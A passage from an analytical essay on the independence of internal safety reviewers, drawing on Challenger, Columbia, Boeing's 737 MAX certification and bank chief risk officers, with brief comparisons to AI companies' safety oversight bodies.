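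While the managers in Utah were talking, McDonald suggested launching in the afternoon, when he expected 48 to 50°F, but heard that conditions at an emergency landing site overseas ruled it out. He kept arguing after the call and gave three reasons to cancel: the seals, the ice, and a storm that was driving away the booster recovery ships. He said he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. NASA's managers told him that these problems were not his concern but that they would pass them on in an advisory capacity.

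They passed on only some of them. Mulloy and his boss, Stanley Reinartz, phoned Aldrich late that night and discussed the ships and the ice. Mulloy did not mention the argument about the seals because he thought his own level of management had resolved it. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, so Thomas had no chance to decide whether to launch in spite of them. He said he would not have launched if he had known, but he said this after the disaster, so it deserves some scepticism.

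These three also did not know that Marshall had placed a launch constraint on the joint after serious seal erosion in 1985. The constraint meant that no shuttle should fly until somebody had dealt with the problem. Mulloy, the manager responsible for keeping the boosters on schedule, could waive it on his own authority. He did so for six flights in a row, and the people above him did not hear about it.

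Challenger launched at 11:38 on Tuesday morning and broke up 73 seconds later. The commission found that the seals in one joint of the right booster had failed.

At a closed hearing, a NASA official told the commission that Thiokol had some concerns but had approved the launch. McDonald, who was attending, spoke up to say that the company had first recommended against it in writing. Thiokol demoted him. After a congressman, Edward Markey, introduced a resolution that threatened its NASA contracts, the company reversed the demotion and put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. He kept his career mainly because people outside the company could punish it for retaliating.

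### NASA's technical authority

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in February 2003. Foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry, killing another seven astronauts. Engineers had asked for photographs of the wing while the crew was still in orbit. Managers did not pursue the request, and the board that investigated the accident found that the engineers had once again had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

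The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation at NASA, quite unlike the "silent safety" system that the Rogers commission had criticised. It found overconfident managers and a safety culture in decline. It recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority. Spaceflight Now reproduces the list of its powers, three of which would have mattered in 1986:

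- Only the authority could grant waivers from technical standards, so a manager like Mulloy could not have lifted the constraint on the seals.
- It would decide what counted as an anomaly. Before Challenger, the booster project had not classed the erosion of O-rings as one, so reports of it did not move up the system.
- It would verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch.

The board also wanted NASA's headquarters to fund the authority directly, so that its engineers would not depend on a programme with a schedule to keep. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, told Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

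NASA adopted the idea in stages. It first set up an Engineering and Safety Center, which it described in its March 2004 plan as providing independent testing, analysis and review. Worried engineers could take problems there, but the center's reviews were advisory. NASA then gave technical authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to selected specialists, and in 2006 moved much of it to the engineering departments of its space centers. Those departments answer to the center directors, not to the programmes. They are closer than a headquarters office would be to the work, but also to the managers they may need to refuse.

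According to BTW Media, an independent task group judged that NASA had met 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the shuttle Discovery flew again in July 2005. On that flight, the fuel tank shed another large piece of foam, and NASA stopped flying shuttles for a year.

The new arrangement had its clearest public test before the next flight. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching because they thought foam from one part of the tank could still damage the shuttle. According to press reports at the time, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and overrode them. He accepted some risk to the shuttle but argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections in writing and did not appeal, partly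 because they agreed that the crew could shelter on the station. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

The safe return does not show that Griffin was right, since shuttles had flown safely with eroding seals many times before Challenger. But NASA handled this disagreement much better than the one in the 1986 teleconference. The objection came from people whose job was to raise it, it reached the head of the agency in their own words, and he had to explain his decision in public. He also gave a reason why being wrong would probably not kill anyone, and nobody at Thiokol or Marshall could have given such a reason. The authority could not veto the administrator's decision, however, so a less careful administrator could have overridden a better objection.

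The shuttle's later record is only weak evidence that the reform worked. NASA lost two of its first 113 shuttle missions, the second being Columbia, and none of the 22 it flew after that before the shuttle retired in 2011. Even at the earlier rate of loss, it would have had about a two in three chance of flying 22 missions without a disaster.

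## Boeing's delegated engineers and banks' chief risk officers

Unlike NASA's technical authority, which does not answer to the programmes it checks, Boeing's certification engineers and banks' chief risk officers work for the companies they check, as do OpenAI's SAG and Anthropic's RSO. Investigators and economists have collected data on the engineers and the risk officers, which is rare for internal reviewers. Boeing's engineers reported pressure from managers, and some still feared retaliation after a reform. Banks with powerful risk officers did better than others in the 2008 financial crisis, but a law that forced banks to appoint risk officers did not measurably make them safer.

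### How Boeing checks its own aircraft

A new airliner cannot enter service in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part, so for more than 50 years it has let qualified people in the industry do some of the work. They witness tests, inspect parts and decide whether a design meets the rules. On these delegated tasks, they hold something close to an internal veto, because Boeing needs them to find that a design complies.

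Under the older system, the FAA itself appointed each representative. Many worked for manufacturers, but each had a regular FAA contact who oversaw their work. One engineer who served under both systems told the Seattle Times that "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if representatives did not decide as the FAA would.

The FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) in 2005 and had it fully in place by 2009, when Boeing joined. The FAA now authorises the company, and the company appoints the representatives. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing paid about 1,500 representatives, and chose and managed them with little FAA involvement. Boeing's managers and advisers stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists. The FAA had wanted this buffer because its specialists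 were getting too many questions.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or roughly one engineer for every 62 representatives. That is a small staff, though OpenAI's SSC has no known staff. The FAA also delegated more to Boeing as the 737 MAX approached certification. Boeing had 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft.

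The case for delegation is reasonable. A manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, and regulators around the world use similar systems. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death. The ODA system was in force for nearly all of that time, so it cannot have made flying generally dangerous. But a good average is weak evidence of how the system handles a new, poorly understood design.

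### What the FAA did not hear about the 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor set off MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. The House committee's Democratic staff spent 18 months investigating, collected about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews. They found several cases in which Boeing's representatives knew something important and the FAA did not:

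- In 2013 a representative approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing feared that calling it a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training.
- In 2016 a representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing decided that this broke no real requirement and made minor adjustments.
- Several representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator. The pilot called the result "catastrophic".
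- In 2017 a representative knew that a warning about conflicting sensor readings did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing went on delivering aircraft with the fault.

Another representative asked what would happen if MCAS received false sensor data, as it later did in both crashes. Colleagues largely dismissed the question, and nobody passed it to the FAA.

No specific rule required representatives to report such concerns. They could refuse to find a design compliant, but they had no grounds to refuse if a worrying design seemed to meet the rules. An AI company's reviewers could have the same problem if their framework lets them object only when a model crosses a listed threshold. On paper, OpenAI's SSC does not have this limit.

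This evidence calls for some caution because the investigators knew which part had failed and could search for every warning about it. Boeing's engineers must have raised thousands of questions during the project, and 24 FAA engineers could not have studied them all. Boeing also disputed the account of the 2013 meeting, saying the team had agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee answered that, according to the same record, the name was for internal use only. The simulator result is harder to excuse because it contradicted Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would react.

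Even when a concern reached the FAA, senior managers there could overrule it. The committee found that they had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists over the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

The FAA could remove a representative who did the job badly, but it rarely did, and one removal under the older system took more than three years. A Boeing manager could reward or punish the same person at the next pay review, so even a representative who feared the FAA and the manager equally would have had more reason to worry about the manager.

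### The 2016 survey

Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, at the height of the 737 MAX's certification. Of the respondents, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. Two senior managers of the aircraft programme told the committee that they knew of the survey but dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant issue.

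The 39% figure does not show how many representatives gave in. Some may have felt pressure and refused anyway, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. But the 29% figure suggests that counting formal complaints is as unreliable as counting vetoes, because reviewers may be keeping quiet. An anonymous survey can help reveal whether they are, and an AI company could run one among its safety staff every year at almost no cost.

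The FAA's safety staff had similar worries. In a survey from late 2019 and early 2020, to which only a quarter of the staff responded, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service said that outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Across the FAA's whole safety organisation, 49% of respondents said they did not report safety concerns because they believed nobody would address them. Yet 69% said they were comfortable reporting them, so doubt that a report would achieve anything seems to have deterred many of them more than fear of punishment.

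### What changed after 2020

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. It requires the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer of large airliners picks as representatives. A supervisor who interferes with their work, for example by threatening or berating them, can face a civil penalty. Manufacturers also may not forbid representatives to talk to the FAA, though the representatives remain on the company's payroll.

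In 2021, Boeing separated the managers of the representatives from the engineers and business units whose designs the representatives check. In 2022, it added an ombudsperson to advise representatives who had concerns.

| | Older system | ODA at Boeing from 2009 | After the 2020 act and Boeing's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints representatives | FAA | Boeing | Boeing, with FAA approval |
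| Who pays those at Boeing | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing |
| Who manages their certification work | An FAA contact oversees it | Boeing | A separate unit inside Boeing |
| How they reach the FAA | Directly | Mostly through Boeing managers and advisers | Boeing may not forbid direct contact |

The act also ordered an outside review. A panel of government and industry experts spent a year on it, interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA, and published its findings in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The panel concluded that Boeing's new structure gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide whom Boeing furloughs first. Some representatives said that after they raised concerns, their bosses treated them differently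 or changed their assignments when they hadn't requested it.

The new reporting lines were only partly put into practice. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, and the written procedures still described the old structure. The company supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career also took part in the annual audit of that engineer's certification work. If that supervisor wanted a design approved, the engineer would have had good reason to worry about refusing.

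Boeing also had an internal reporting system called Speak Up, but employees doubted it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. Managers could end up investigating complaints from within their own reporting chain. Koenig (2024) reported that employees who check Boeing's planes still questioned whether they could raise problems without fear of retaliation.

FAA staff also described cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the representative and the FAA's oversight team, without consulting either. Any system of review may need overrides, but managers can't weigh an objection they haven't heard, and a representative who learns that Boeing bypassed them may object less next time.

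The panel's evidence was mostly qualitative. It did not report what share of representatives feared retaliation, so its findings can't be compared directly with the 2016 figures of 39% and 29%. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed employees before the interviews, which may have made them more guarded. Boeing could not supply measures of whether its reforms had worked. The panel calculated that product safety made up only about 4% of executives' annual bonuses for 2022, although safety was the top priority in Boeing's policy that year.

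In September 2024 the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, and said it was tracking each one (FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024)). A year later, it proposed to fine Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA alleged, among other things, that a representative had found that a 737 MAX did not comply, and that a Boeing employee had then pressed the representative to sign off on it to meet a delivery schedule. The alleged pressure, which came while the panel was still at work, was the kind the 2020 act was meant to stop.

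### Measuring the standing of a risk officer

A bank's chief risk officer watches for loans and trades that could ruin the bank. Traders and executives often have reason to take these risks because the profits raise this year's bonus and the losses may not come for years. Many companies have a similar role, but banks publish enough about pay, committees and losses for economists to test whether the officer's standing within the bank matters.

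Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, a paper that the Journal of Finance published the following year, built an index from six facts about each bank:

1. It has a chief risk officer or an equivalent.
2. That person is an executive officer.
3. That person is one of the bank's five best-paid executives.
4. How large the officer's pay is compared with the chief executive's, leaving out the officer's stock and options.
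5. The board's risk committee has an independent director with experience in banking or finance.
6. The committee meets more often than the average for all the banks.

They combined these into a single score using principal component analysis, which weights the items to capture as much of their shared variation as possible. The sample was 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. The index covers 1994 to 2009.

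Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the risk of rare, very large losses. For each year, they averaged the losses on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days, about 12 or 13 days. The typical figure was 4.7%.

Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had a smaller share of bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets, and better stock returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

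The simple correlation between the index and the next year's tail risk was negative but not statistically significant. Larger banks and those with big derivatives businesses tended to have stronger risk officers, and the link became clear only after Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted for such differences. The adjustment was sensible, but the result depends on whether they adjusted for the right things.

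Only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994. All of them did by 2008, but some still did much worse than others in the crisis. The officer was among a bank's five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of the yearly observations. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite a study that found mortgage lenders with relatively well-paid risk managers made loans that defaulted less often.

High pay can be a sign of standing, but its form also matters. The index leaves out the officer's stock and options, which rise in value when the bank's gambles pay off. An officer who holds a lot of stock may therefore have a reason not to object, as Anthropic's RSO does.

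### Do risk officers make banks safer?

Cautious banks may both empower their risk officers and take less risk, which could make the officers look effective even if they aren't. Suppose risk officers have no effect on losses, and that in a crisis 10 cautious banks lose 2% each and 10 bold ones lose 8% each. If eight of the cautious banks and two of the bold ones have a powerful risk officer, the banks with powerful officers lose 3.2% on average and the others lose 6.8%, so the officers appear to have cut losses by about half.

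Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with high tail risk in 1998, the year of Russia's financial crisis, had weaker risk management in the following decade. This suggests that some banks have a lasting appetite for risk that affects both their losses and their treatment of risk officers. To account for this, the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any trait that does not change.

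A bank's attitude to risk can change, however. After a bad scare, it might cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year, and the officer would seem to deserve the credit. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical techniques meant to separate the officer's effect from the effect of a change in attitude. One relied on changes in risk management at similar banks, which might push a bank to strengthen its own for reasons unrelated to its appetite for risk. But similar banks often get the same scare at the same time, so this does not fully solve the problem. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changing attitudes cannot explain the whole result.

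The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made a better test possible by requiring listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already complied. If the committees and officers reduced risk, it should have fallen more at the banks that had to add them. The paper also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, which should have been similar apart from the legal requirement.

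They found no reduction in risk from either requirement. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) gives the results of the final version of the study, which extended the data to 2018. Of 120 statistical tests, 3% showed significantly lower risk, 14% significantly higher risk, and 83% no significant effect. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about 2.5% in each direction, so the few favourable results could easily be luck. The 14% is more than chance would produce, but the tests overlap heavily, so it is weak evidence that the officers did harm.

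These results are compatible with those of Ellul and Yerramilli, because the two studies measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli's index measures how much standing a risk officer has, whereas the later study tests what happens when a reluctant bank has to appoint one. Dodd-Frank required the officer to have relevant experience and to report directly to both the chief executive and the risk committee. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from public filings whether officers met these requirements, so they could test only the effect of having someone with the title. Their final study also had too few banks near the $50 billion threshold to use its second method on risk officers, so it offers less evidence about them than about committees.

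Two studies linked hiring a chief risk officer to more risk from derivatives between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because managers felt freer to take risks once somebody else was responsible for safety. Another study found that risk committees financial companies set up voluntarily were largely symbolic. A law requiring every AI company to appoint a safety officer might therefore achieve little unless it also specified what the officer could stop and who could dismiss them.

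### Reporting to the board

Giving a risk officer direct access to the board could help more than the title alone. In a 2012 paper on banks in the financial crisis, Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive had better share returns in 2007 and 2008. Having a risk committee made no difference, according to a summary by Balasubramanyan and colleagues.

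The result is plausible, since a chief executive can soften criticism of their own plans before the directors see it, but it has the same weakness as the index. A board that insists on hearing directly from its risk officer is probably more careful in other ways too, and the Dodd-Frank study did not isolate the effect of the reporting line. Share returns are also an imperfect measure, since a bank can do well for its shareholders while others bear some of the risk.

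### Dismissing the risk officer

A risk officer's reporting line is of little use if the chief executive can dismiss the officer. Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, until its chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in 2004. In February 2009, a few months after HBOS needed a government-backed rescue, Moore told a committee of the British Parliament that he had warned the board about the bank's rapid growth and its sales culture. He also said HBOS had replaced him with a sales manager who had never worked in risk.

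HBOS replied that the accounting firm KPMG had investigated Moore's claims and found no merit in them. Moore objected that KPMG was not independent, because it was also the bank's auditor. Crosby denied the claims but resigned as deputy chairman of Britain's financial regulator. It is unclear whether keeping Moore would have saved the bank, because his warnings were mostly about selling to ordinary customers, while many of the largest losses came from loans to companies.

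HBOS can be faulted even if Moore was wrong. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that successive group risk directors at the bank lacked experience in risk management and knew that their chances of promotion were in other parts of the bank. Their careers, like those of Boeing's representatives, depended on people they might have to refuse.

In November 2009, Sir David Walker's review of British bank governance recommended that a bank should need its board's agreement before removing its chief risk officer. It also recommended that the board's chairman or the head of its pay committee approve the officer's pay. The first requirement would have forced Crosby to explain a dismissal to the directors beforehand, though they might well have agreed with him.
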